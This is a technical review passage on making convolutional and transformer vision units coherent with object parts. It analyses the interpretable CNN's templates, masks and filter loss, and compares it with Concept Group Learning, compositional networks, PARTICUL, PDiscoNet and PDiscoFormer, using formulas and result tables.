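Many recent vision models are transformers, which have no convolutional filters in most of their layers. Their closest equivalent to an activation map is often an attention map, which shows how much an attention head draws on each patch of the image. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) selects heads to find the object that a phrase refers to. It first keeps the heads that give the most attention to the image as a whole. It then turns each head's attention map into a black-and-white mask, calculates an entropy from the sizes of the connected regions, and keeps the ten heads with the lowest entropy. Entropy is low when the attention forms one cluster.

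This method selects by compactness, so it assumes that an object's patches lie close together. This assumption is safer for whole objects than for parts, which often come in pairs. The heads also don't have to be consistent about parts, because the target changes with the phrase.

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and trains new features on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small model that rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few learned features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) trained a spatial version on DINOv2, a vision transformer. This version scored 25.9 for coherence within labelled regions, compared with 15.5 for a standard sparse autoencoder. The best feature for each labelled class also matched the class better, with a score of 65.4 instead of 57.5. Picking the best feature inflates both matching scores,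 but comparing them is still informative because the two autoencoders had the same number of features to pick from.

### Units that look consistent by chance

When researchers select the most consistent of several hundred units, some may have been consistent only by chance. Suppose a layer has 512 units that don't detect heads, but each peaks near the bird's head in a quarter of photographs by accident. Each unit has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in at least four out of five photographs, so on average eight units would pass an 80% test on five photographs and look like head detectors. On five new photographs, each of the eight would again have only a 1 in 64 chance of passing. If the researchers had used 20 photographs from the start, almost certainly none would have passed.

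Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a general bound for this problem. They consider the choice among many concepts for one unit, but the same argument covers the choice among many units for one part. If the score is a simple proportion, such as the share of images in which a unit hits the part, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all measured scores lie within

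$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true values, where $C$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of images. For 512 units and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.50 with 20 images, 0.22 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. For one unit chosen in advance, it is 0.30, 0.14 and 0.04. A researcher can get the smaller margin by selecting a unit on one set of images and scoring it on another.

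The bound assumes a random sample of images, so it doesn't apply when a unit is scored only on the images that activate it most. Scoring units this way also makes them look better. In the experiment with human judges, 59 of the annotated parts appeared to have a detector, compared with 34 when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted every instance and every false alarm. They attribute the difference largely to the judges seeing only the top ten images.

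The selection methods differ in how well they guard against chance matches. Simon and Rodner have about 30 training photographs per species, or roughly six for each of the five views. Choosing ten of 512 units based on six photographs makes chance matches likely. Keeping the units that recur across many species removes most of these matches, and the classification results come from separate test photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose and scored their combinations on the same images. They reran the search ten times for one part and got almost the same score each time, so the search is reliable, but the combinations might still do worse on new images.

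Held-out images don't expose a unit that always fires at the same position, because it will do the same on new photographs with a similar layout. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which could help. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers deliberately hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Repeating Simon and Rodner's analysis on a random network would show how many units fit a constellation without having learned anything about birds.

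## How does the interpretable CNN tie each filter to one object part?

Selecting units can only identify the coherent ones that ordinary training produces. Zhang and colleagues instead change the training so that each unit in the last convolutional layers fires in one region of one kind of object. Their interpretable CNN learns from the same photographs and class labels as an ordinary network, without part annotations. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the later journal version, also reports results with half of the method left out.

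The method combines a mask and a filter loss, which use the same set of templates. The mask deletes activation far from a map's peak every time the network processes an image. The filter loss, an extra term in the training objective, discourages such activation from arising.

### Templates and masks

A template is a grid of the same size as the activation map. It describes what the map should look like if the unit's part is at a particular position. A map of $n$ by $n$ cells has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position $\mu$ where the part could be. The value of template $T_\mu$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is

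$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The double bars denote the number of steps from $\mu$ along rows and columns, $\beta$ sets how fast the values fall with distance, and $\tau$ is a small constant, $0.5/n^2$. Images that don't contain the part share one negative template, with $-\tau$ in every cell.

Without the factor $\tau$, a positive template for an 8 by 8 map with $\beta = 4$, the value used in 2017, is 1 at its centre, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three, and −1 at four or more. To measure how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies each activation by the template value in the same cell and adds up the products. A map with 8 at its peak and 1 in each of the four neighbouring cells scores 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 10 on the template centred on its peak. A map with two peaks of 6, five steps apart in the same row,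 scores 6 − 6 = 0 on a template centred on either peak, and no other positive template fits it better. Both maps have a total activation of 12, so both score −12 on the negative template, and their positive scores differ only because the activations are arranged differently.

Two responses can still count as one if they are close together. On VGG-16's maps, the positive area of a template extends 48 pixels from its centre, measured in the photograph. A cat's eyes may well be closer together than that, and a unit that responds to both can then fit a single template.

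To apply the mask, the network finds the strongest cell $\hat\mu$ of a map $x$, multiplies the map cell by cell with the template centred there, and replaces negative results with zero:

$$x^{\text{masked}} = \max(x \circ T_{\hat\mu},\, 0)$$

In the first example (again without $\tau$), the peak of 8 remains and its neighbours shrink to 0.5. In the second, one peak remains and the other disappears. Both masked maps show a single compact patch, although the second unit responded in two places.

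The mask stays in place after training, when the network has no class label for the photograph. It therefore always uses a positive template, even when the part is absent. If a bird unit responds weakly to a photograph of a cat, its masked map still shows a compact patch around its strongest cell.

### The filter loss

The loss treats the choice of template as a random variable and asks how much a map reveals about it. This quantity is the mutual information between the unit's maps $X$ and the templates $T$, and the loss is its negative:

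$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X;T) = -\sum_{T} p(T) \sum_{x} p(x \mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum in the exponent is the fit from the example. $Z_T$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over all images, and $p(x)$ is the average of $p(x \mid T)$ over the templates. In the papers' settings, all $n^2 + 1$ templates, including the negative one, have the same prior probability.

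Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the template before seeing the map, $H(T)$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The first quantity is constant, because the prior probabilities are fixed. The second splits into two questions: whether the map matches the negative template or some positive one, and, if positive, which position it matches. With $T^-$ for the negative template and $T^+$ for the positive ones, the loss becomes

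$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(T) + H(\{T^-, T^+\} \mid X) + \sum_x p(T^+, x)\,H(T^+ \mid X = x)$$

The middle term is the inter-category entropy, which is low if each map shows clearly whether the unit has responded. The last term is the spatial entropy, which is low if the activation points to a single position.

The loss also requires a category for each unit, so the method assigns each unit to the category whose images produce the highest average total activation. The training target is the positive template at the map's peak for images of that category and the negative template for all other images. Training approximates the gradient using only this target template, pushing each cell's activation in proportion to the template's value there. This raises activation near the peak and lowers it further away on images of the unit's category, and lowers all activation on other images. The ordinary classification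 loss acts on the same units at the same time.

In a VGG-16 trained on six kinds of animals with a yes-or-no output for each, the filter loss made units more selective for their own category. With the loss, a unit's average peak was 11.6 times as high on its own category as on the others, compared with 3.1 times without it.

The peaks also grew, from 40.5 to 948.9 on the unit's own category, possibly because the constant $\tau$ is small. On an 8-by-8 grid, $\tau$ is 1/128, so the first example map is only about 1.2 times as likely under its best template as under one on the far side of the grid, if the two templates have equal $Z_T$. If every activation were ten times larger, the ratio would be 5.6. A unit can therefore lower its loss by responding more strongly as well as more compactly. But the growth varied a lot between networks. In VGG-M, a shallower network, with a single six-way output,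 the average peak rose only from 4.7 to 6.2.

### Does the loss require the same part each time?

*Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018) reuses the loss in a network trained to explain another network. It argues that a unit with high mutual information is likely to represent the same object part in different images. However, the formula does not refer to parts. The unit from earlier that alternates between a bird's head and foot has one clean peak in every image. Each of its maps matches exactly one template, so its loss can be as low as that of a true head detector.

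The filter loss directly rewards a unit for compact activation and attachment to one category, but not for responding to the same part across images. A unit applies the same weights everywhere, so whatever triggers it in different photographs must have something in common, and the classification loss favours features that distinguish the category. Both make it more likely that a compact unit follows one part, but neither guarantees it.

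The formula at least rewards a unit little for firing at a fixed position. If a unit produced an identical map for every image, each template would assign the same probability to every image, and the mutual information would be zero. A unit that fired at one position for all birds and did not fire otherwise would increase the mutual information much more by separating the categories than by its position.

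*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) applies the loss to a network's top convolutional layer to explain its predictions in terms of object parts. If a unit responds to the head in some images and the foot in others, these explanations will sometimes name the wrong part.

### How much did the units improve?

Zhang and colleagues modified four networks from 2012 to 2014: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They applied the mask and the loss to all the units in the last convolutional layer, then added another layer above it with the same mask and loss. The added layer had 256 units in AlexNet and 512 in the others. The lower layers started from weights trained on ImageNet, and training then adjusted the whole network. In most experiments, each network had to distinguish one kind of animal, cropped to its bounding box, from other images. They treated even the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011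 as a single category.

The main measure, part interpretability, is based on *Network Dissection*. It treats the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, over all positions and images, as active and scales the active cells up to image regions. It then calculates how often the region overlaps a given part with an IoU above 0.2. The unit's score is this frequency for the part it overlaps most often, and the network's score is the average over units.

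| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |

These are averages over six animals from VOC Part, a dataset with outlined object parts. The score rose for every animal and network except sheep in VGG-S, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

The comparison favours the interpretable networks because it scores their maps after masking. The mask has removed any second peak, while an ordinary unit's map still contains all of its activation. The threshold may add to this advantage. On 14-by-14 maps, the strongest 0.5% is about one cell per image. An ordinary unit may have several cells above the threshold in one photograph and none in the next, and a photograph with none counts as a miss. The mask weakens everything around the peak, so it should spread the cells above the threshold more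 evenly across photographs. A fair test would apply the same mask to an ordinary network's maps before scoring them, but neither paper reports this.

Location instability doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the position of the peak. It also fell, but part of the improvement came from the extra layer. On the CUB birds, an ordinary VGG-16 scored 0.137, the same network with an extra ordinary layer 0.097, and the interpretable network 0.076, so the extra layer alone produced about two thirds of the improvement. For AlexNet, the three scores were 0.150, 0.118 and 0.070, and the extra layer produced 40% of the improvement.

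The journal version also gives the names that people assigned to units by hand. Both papers report that the top layer usually represents heads. This was true for cats, where people named 56% of the units as eye detectors and 33% as nose or mouth detectors. But they named 75% of the units for horses and 52% for sheep as torso detectors. The torso fills the middle of a tightly cropped photograph, so a unit that merely peaks near the centre would probably get the same name. In each animal's list, the named parts account for all of the units, leaving no share for units that people couldn't name.

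### What did it cost?

Accuracy fell in all the single-category experiments. On the VOC Part animals, VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 98.66% to 95.39%, so its error rate more than tripled. AlexNet lost about 1.5 points on the same images and only 0.24 points on birds.

Accuracy rose when the networks had to choose among the six animals, from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying early in training what each unit represents makes later learning easier. The additional layer could also explain the improvement, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with an extra layer.

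Single units also became better at distinguishing birds from random images. In the journal version, classifying images by one unit's peak activation alone, with the best possible threshold, reached an average accuracy of 82.4% in VGG-16, up from 72.1%. This shows that the units respond more selectively to birds, but a unit could do so without following a particular part.

Adversarial images contain small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. The interpretable networks were usually easier to fool with these images, as judged by the root mean square, over the image, of the change needed.

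| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 0.00302 | 0.00243 |
| VGG-S | 0.00305 | 0.00266 |
| VGG-16 | 0.00293 | 0.00280 |

According to the journal version, the difference arises because the interpretable networks rely on parts and ignore textures. The difference is only 4% for VGG-16, far smaller than the variation between images, so the evidence for a loss of robustness comes mainly from the other two networks.

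### What happens without the filter loss?

The journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, tests what the loss contributes by training networks with the masks but without the loss. It reports results for all four versions of each network. The table gives the location instability of the top layer, which Zhang and colleagues added, averaged over the six animal categories in VOC Part.

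| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Masks only | Masks and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The loss has almost no effect on the score. Masks alone improve AlexNet's score from 0.140 to 0.089, and adding the loss improves it by another 0.001. In VGG-16, the loss makes the score slightly worse.

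The pattern is different one layer further down, in the first interpretable layer. The next table gives VGG-16 results for the six VOC Part animals and 30 ImageNet animals. Purity is the share of activation near the peak, measured before masking.

| First interpretable layer | Ordinary | Masks only | Masks and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location instability, 6 animals | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Location instability, 30 animals | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |
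| Purity, 6 animals | not reported | 0.370 | 0.566 |
| Purity, 30 animals | not reported | 0.372 | 0.595 |

In this layer, masks barely reduce location instability, from 0.139 to 0.134. Location instability depends only on the strongest cell in a map, and masking doesn't change which cell that is, because the template has its highest value there. The small improvement must therefore come from the way the weights adapt to the masks during training.

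The top layer, by contrast, receives maps that the first layer's masks have already filtered. In VGG-16, each top-layer unit receives 512 of these maps, each with at most one small patch of activation. The unit can respond only near these patches, and it will tend to respond most where many of them overlap. The peaks of individual first-layer units may shift from photograph to photograph, but the place where most of them gather probably shifts less, just as an average of many guesses varies less than a single guess.

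If this explanation is right, the top layer could become stable without any unit in either layer following one part. Many top-layer units would peak close to one another in the same photograph. Researchers could test this by measuring the distances between the units' peaks, or by removing only the first layer's masks. The journal version reports neither test. The high share of units named as torso detectors for horses and sheep would fit the explanation, although the torso is also the largest part.

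The loss makes activations much more compact, raising purity by about half in VGG-16 and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. But 43% of the activation in VGG-16 still falls outside the area around the peak. The mask then deletes it, so the maps people usually see look much cleaner than the activations the units compute.

Stability in the first layer improves much less than purity. With both components, VGG-16 has an instability of 0.126 on the six animals, about the same as the 0.125 in the top layer of a network with one extra ordinary layer. This fits the design of the loss, which rewards a single peak but doesn't require it to be on the same part each time. The result is somewhat better on 30 animals, where the loss lowers instability from 0.136 to 0.118.

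The masks also account for much of the drop in accuracy. On the VOC Part animals, AlexNet fell from 95.40% to 93.98% with masks alone and to 93.93% with masks and the loss term together. VGG-S fell from 97.74% to 93.83% with masks alone, but adding the loss term raised it to 95.47%. VGG-16 was the exception, since adding the loss term lowered its accuracy from 97.02% with masks alone to 95.39%.

The journal version doesn't report part interpretability for the networks without the loss, so it is unknown how much of VGG-16's rise from 0.495 to 0.770 the masks alone would have produced.

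### A different mask in the public code

Both papers describe a mask centred on the strongest cell. A PyTorch implementation of the method from Wen Shen's account, ada-shen (2020), centres the mask on the average position of the activation by default, but a switch in the code centres it on the strongest cell instead.

In the example map with two peaks five steps apart, the average position lies between them, two steps from one and three from the other. The template is zero or negative at both distances, so the mask deletes both peaks and leaves nothing. If activation is spread over the whole grid, the average position is near the centre, whatever the photograph shows. The mask then keeps a central patch, which can lower location instability in tightly cropped photographs even if the filter detects no part.

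The published results may well come from a mask at the peak, as the papers describe, but anyone who tries to reproduce them with this code's default settings is testing a different method. The argument that a mask can't move its own map's peak doesn't apply to that method.

### Assumptions and later networks

The method assumes that each image contains a single object. If a photograph shows two sparrows, a head unit should fire twice, but the loss penalises the second response and the mask deletes it. The journal version lists this as a limitation. It also notes that the method doesn't suit textures, which is why the loss is applied only to high layers.

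Another assumption is that categories don't share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue in the journal version that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings, so separate units can detect them. A general eye detector would violate this assumption, because the loss would push it to activate for only one kind of animal. They planned to design units for shared parts and for textures.

Giving each unit to one category also leaves fewer units per category as the number of categories grows. With 512 units, a network for 30 animals has about 17 units per animal, while a network for 200 bird species would have two or three per species. According to the journal version, accuracy is likely to suffer unless the layer becomes much larger. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, from 2020, relaxes the rule with a gate that learns to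 assign each unit to one or a few classes and passes its activation only for those classes. But Shen and colleagues object that such units represent classes, not particular parts or regions.

Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks such as ResNet, in which skip connections add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones. A single map can mix patterns from several filters, so it is less clear what a unit's map represents. The PyTorch implementation supports these networks anyway, but in its ResNet version the masked layer's input maps already contain such sums, so the objection still applies.

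Shen and colleagues, a group that includes Quanshi Zhang, the first author of the original papers, trained interpretable versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 is a 2016 network that, like ResNet-18, passes earlier maps forward. The table shows single-category accuracy in percent.

| Network | Photographs | Ordinary | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOC Part animals | 97.77 | 93.30 |
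| ResNet-18 | CUB birds | 99.81 | 97.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | VOC Part animals | 98.29 | 96.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | CUB birds | 99.92 | 99.22 |

The method can therefore train these networks, with a loss of accuracy similar to that in the older ones. In ResNet-18, the error rate on VOC Part animals tripled. Both interpretable networks matched the ordinary networks' 100% accuracy at telling faces from other images.

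It is harder to judge whether the units follow parts as well as they did in VGG-16, because Shen and colleagues used their own measures of inconsistency and diversity rather than location instability. They found that the units covered only small, ball-shaped areas and together accounted for less of the image than the units of their own compositional network. For some interpretable CNNs, the active regions were so small that no threshold gave a high diversity. At the same diversity, the compositional network was also more consistent. It compares the maps of different units instead of using templates.

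## What other training losses make maps coherent, and what do they assume?

The template loss specifies what a unit's map should look like. Other training losses constrain the relation between the maps of different units, between neighbouring cells of one map, or between the maps of a photograph before and after a rotation. All of these losses rely on assumptions about what parts look like, and real concepts that don't fit those assumptions become harder for the network to learn.

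### Units that respond in the same place

Varshneya and colleagues divide the units of each layer into equal groups before training, and train each group to represent one concept. They expect several units to capture a concept more robustly than a single unit could. Their method, Concept Group Learning, adds three terms to the classification loss. The first makes the units of a group respond in the same places. The second is the spatial loss described earlier, which makes each map compact. The third makes some groups more important than others.

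The group loss and the spatial loss work on a soft version of each map. For a unit with activations $a$ before the ReLU step, the soft map is

$$\psi = \sigma\left(P_1\,\frac{a}{S} + P_2\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $S$ is the standard deviation of the unit's activations over the current batch of images, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are two learned numbers that all units share. Each value stands for the probability that the unit is active at that position. The group loss then compares randomly chosen pairs of units from the same group:

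$$D(\psi_1,\psi_2) = \frac{2\,\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_2\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}$$

The double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. For maps that contain only zeros and ones, $D$ equals 1 minus the IoU. If two units each respond in four cells and share two of them, their IoU is 2/6 and $D$ is 0.67.

On its own, the group loss has a trivial solution. If $P_1$ shrank to zero, every soft map would have the same value in every cell, so all the units' maps would be identical. The spatial loss penalizes this, because an even map has a large spread. Neither loss requires a group to respond to the same part in every photograph, so a whole group could respond to the head in one and the foot in the next.

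The remaining term, the block norm, replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights:

$$R_{\text{bn}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{g} \lVert w_{gl}\rVert$$

Here $w_{gl}$ contains all the weights of group $g$ in layer $l$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay penalises the squares themselves, so shrinking a group that is already small lowers the penalty very little. Reducing a group's norm from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the squared penalty by 0.03 but the block norm by 0.1, as much as a reduction from 1.0 to 0.9 does. The block norm can therefore push unimportant groups all the way to zero. Its formula doesn't include activation maps.

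Varshneya and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images, each with two figures that could be squares, circles or triangles in red, blue or green. This gives 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. A small network was trained to detect whether an image contained a square. With ordinary weight decay, its second layer had units for 10 of the 15 concepts. These were all three colours and seven combinations, but no shape regardless of colour, not even the square. An intermediate version of the method raised the number to 12, and using all three terms raised it to 14. When the labels instead named both figures and their colours, the network learned the concepts very well with or without the extra terms.

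On photographs, they counted unique detectors, the different labelled concepts that units in a layer match, and summed the counts across layers. For AlexNet on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the total rose from 130 to 173 with the block norm alone and to 185 with all three terms. So 43 of the 55 additional detectors appeared with the block norm alone, which ignores where units respond. In a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, the total rose from 148 to 157 with the block norm and to 166 with all three terms, so half of the gain came with the block norm. On ImageNet, the whole method raised the total only slightly, from 136 to 141 for AlexNet and from 259 to 266 for VGG-16.

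Even the block norm's share of the increase is uncertain. Varshneya and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch but took the ordinary ones from public repositories, so other differences in training may explain part of the increase from 130 to 173. The increase from 173 to 185 doesn't have this problem, but it combines the effects of the group loss and the spatial loss. They show example maps but don't score them for compactness or consistency.

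Accuracy changed little. On Places365, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 51.14% to 50.46%, and VGG-16's stayed at 54.91%. On ImageNet, both networks lost about 1.2 points, slightly more than the paper's stated "less than 1 percent".

### Groups that form during training

Shen and colleagues also train groups of units to share a region, but their compositional network chooses the groups as it learns. It measures the similarity of two units by the correlation between their maps over all training images:

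$$s_{ij} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X_i, X_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

$X_i$ is the set of all maps of unit $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. The similarity is 2 if two units always rise and fall together at the same positions, 1 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they are exact opposites. The covariance subtracts each unit's average map, so responding equally strongly at the same position in every photograph does not increase a unit's similarity to others. Two units with fixed positions would still correlate if the strength of their responses rose and fell together.

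For each of the $K$ groups, let $W_k$ be the sum of the similarities among the group's own units, and $T_k$ the sum of the similarities between the group's units and all units in the layer. Both sums include each unit's similarity to itself. The loss is

$$\text{Loss} = -\left(\frac{W_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{W_K}{T_K}\right)$$

Suppose a layer has two groups of two units. If all four units produce identical maps, the ratio for each group is 0.5. It is 0.6 if all four maps are unrelated, and 0.67 if the maps match within each group but are unrelated between groups. It reaches 1 only if the maps match within each group and are opposite between groups. The loss therefore favours groups that each respond where the others don't.

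With the network's weights fixed, finding the best groups is the same problem as spectral clustering, a standard way to cluster items by similarity. Training alternates between adjusting the weights over all training images and regrouping the units by spectral clustering. For networks that distinguish several categories, a further loss pushes each group to respond to only a few of them.

The loss rewards agreement between units, whether or not their activations are compact. A hundred units that respond to the whole sky satisfy it as well as a hundred units that respond to a bird's head. Shen and colleagues intend this, and give the sky as an example of a region a unit may represent even though it has no specific structure. The result also depends on the layer, and in a middle layer of VGG-16 the loss tended to produce units for textures and local shapes rather than parts.

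At equal diversity, the units of compositional networks were less inconsistent than those of ordinary networks. Shen and colleagues report both measures as curves, and their choice of settings probably helped the compositional networks. For birds and other animals, they used five groups, so an average group contains 20% of the units, the same share that must respond at a pixel for it to count towards diversity. One group responding together can reach that threshold, while units that respond more independently often won't. The members of a group also produce similar maps, so an average over hundreds of units reflects little more than five patterns.

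The table gives the accuracy, in percent, at telling one kind of animal from other images, averaged over the VOC Part animals.

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable CNN | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 | not tested | 97.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 | not tested | 98.14 |

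Here the compositional networks lost less accuracy than the interpretable CNNs, except with DenseNet-121 on birds, where the compositional network reached 98.83% and the interpretable CNN 99.22%. With VGG-16 classifying six animals, the compositional network reached 87.51%, down from 89.71% for the ordinary network, whereas the interpretable CNN had improved on the ordinary network.

### Part detectors on top of a network

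Part-discovery networks learn a small number of part detectors from the activations of a whole layer, and they aren't trained to make single units coherent. A coherent part map from one of these detectors is therefore no evidence that any single unit in the layer tracks a part.

In the simplest case, a detector is a direction, a weighted combination of units. In *PARTICUL*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022) freeze a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and learn one weight per unit for each detector, so six detectors need only 3,072 weights. Each detector adds up the weighted maps and applies a softmax over all positions, so the values are positive and sum to 1.

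Two losses shape the resulting part maps $P_i$. The locality loss finds the 3-by-3 window that contains the most activation and rewards the share inside it:

$$L_{\text{loc}} = -\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\operatorname{mean}_x \max_{h,w}\,(P_i(x) * u)_{hw}$$

where $p$ is the number of detectors, $x$ an image and $u$ a 3-by-3 window of ones. The value for one map is −1 if all activation lies inside one window, and −0.5 if it is split evenly between two distant cells. The unicity loss penalises detectors that pile up on the same cell:

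$$L_{\text{uni}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \max\Big(0,\; \max_{h,w}\sum_{i=1}^{p} P_i(x)_{hw} - 1\Big)$$

Without the unicity loss, all the detectors trained on birds converged on the head. With it, six detectors scored 0.87 on a measure that is 1 if they all respond in different places and 1/6 if they all respond in the same place. But the loss applies to single cells, so two detectors can respond to adjacent cells on the same head without penalty. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed some apparent redundancy around the head.

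The softmax always produces a complete map, even when the part is missing, much as the mask of the interpretable CNN always leaves a patch. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore compare a detector's strongest response before the softmax with its usual range in the training images. For a detector that seemed to follow legs, these responses were clearly weaker in 2,080 photographs annotated as having hidden legs, which is good evidence that it does follow them. The evidence for the other detectors consists of example pictures and classification accuracy. A classifier that used eight detectors recognised 82.3% of birds correctly, and one that used two recognised 70.1%, compared with 83.3% for a fine-tuned VGG-19 that used the whole image. As with the constellation method, good accuracy doesn't show that each detector keeps to one part.

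*PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tunes a whole ResNet-101 to classify images from their parts. Each part has a learned vector, and so does the background. At every position, the network compares the activations with these vectors and divides the position among them according to similarity. The parts compete for each position, whereas in PARTICUL the positions compete for each detector. The network bases its classification on the average activations in each part's region. During training, it randomly drops whole parts so that it can't rely on just one.

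Four further losses describe what the parts should be like. The concentration loss penalises the vertical and horizontal variance of each part map $A^k$:

$$L_{\text{conc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\sigma_v^2(A^k) + \sigma_h^2(A^k)\right)$$

The orthogonality loss adds up the cosine similarities between the average activations $v^k$ of different parts, so that the parts differ in content:

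$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_k\sum_{l\neq k}\cos(v^k, v^l)$$

The equivariance loss applies a random shift, rotation or rescaling $T$ to the image, reverses it on the new part map, and compares the result with the original map:

$$L_{\text{equiv}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(A^k(X),\; T^{-1}(A^k(T(X)))\right)$$

Finally, a presence loss requires each part to appear somewhere in every batch of images, though not in every image.

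### Compact regions or short boundaries?

The concentration loss is similar to Varshneya and colleagues' spatial loss, but it squares the distances and so penalises distant activation more heavily. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, object that this suits birds but not plants, which may have many flowers and long, irregular stems. They replace it with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

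$$L_{\text{tv}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{i,j}\left|\nabla a_{ij}^k\right|$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map, and $\nabla a$ is the change in value from one cell to the next. For a map of zeros and ones, the sum is roughly the length of the region's boundary. The table compares the two penalties, before scaling, for regions of 32 cells each.

| Region | Variance | Boundary length |
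|---|---|---|
| One block of 4 by 8 cells | 6.5 | 24 |
| Two 4-by-4 blocks, centres 6 cells apart | 11.5 | 32 |
| Two 4-by-4 blocks, centres 12 cells apart | 38.5 | 32 |
| A strip of 2 by 16 cells | 21.5 | 36 |
| 32 isolated cells | depends on their positions | 128 |

Total variation penalizes scattered cells heavily, but its penalty is no larger for two flowers at opposite ends of a photograph than for two flowers close together. Under concentration, the distance between the flowers accounts for most of the penalty.

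PDiscoFormer also adds an entropy loss, which encourages the model to assign each position clearly to one part, and a loss that encourages it to label areas near the image border as background. Its backbone is the vision transformer DINOv2, with nearly all weights frozen. On photographs of flowers, two parts together had an average IoU of 73.6% with the outlined flowers. With PDiscoNet's losses, the same transformer reached 4.9%.

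Both groups removed one loss at a time to measure what each contributes. The next table gives the normalised mutual information (NMI) between discovered and annotated parts, which is 100 if they correspond one to one and 0 if they are unrelated. The mixed objects are animals and vehicles from PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined parts. PDiscoNet used 8 parts for these objects and PDiscoFormer used 25, while both used 16 for birds.

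| Loss removed | PDiscoNet, birds | PDiscoNet, mixed objects | PDiscoFormer, birds | PDiscoFormer, mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 27.1 | 73.4 | 44.7 |
| Concentration or total variation | 52.4 | 19.7 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| Equivariance | 40.2 | 17.6 | 56.9 | 43.4 |
| Orthogonality | 36.1 | 16.3 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Presence of parts | 55.2 | 12.2 | 61.0 | 34.0 |

On birds, the losses that shape the regions add only 4.4 points of NMI in PDiscoNet and 2.6 in PDiscoFormer, while removing the equivariance loss lowers NMI by about 17 points in both. So most of the agreement with annotated bird parts doesn't come from making regions compact or smooth. Shape matters more for mixed objects, where removing the total variation loss lowers PDiscoFormer's NMI by 11 points.

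Total variation has a further drawback in convolutional networks. When Aniraj and colleagues applied their losses to a ResNet-101, NMI on birds with 16 parts was 35.6, compared with 56.9 for PDiscoNet on the same backbone. On flowers, training collapsed, with accuracies below 9%, whereas PDiscoNet reached 77.5% to 83.1%. On mixed objects, NMI was also lower than PDiscoNet's, but the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was higher, at 29.6 compared with 8.8 with eight parts.

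Aniraj and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet need a strong assumption about shape, and that the transformer doesn't because it was trained by self-supervision, without labels. They changed both the architecture and the training method, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Compactness losses are still used with convolutional networks. For example, *Beyond Patches* (2025), which uses a ResNet-50 to learn prototypes for parts, combines a loss that favors condensed, contiguous regions with equivariance and presence losses.

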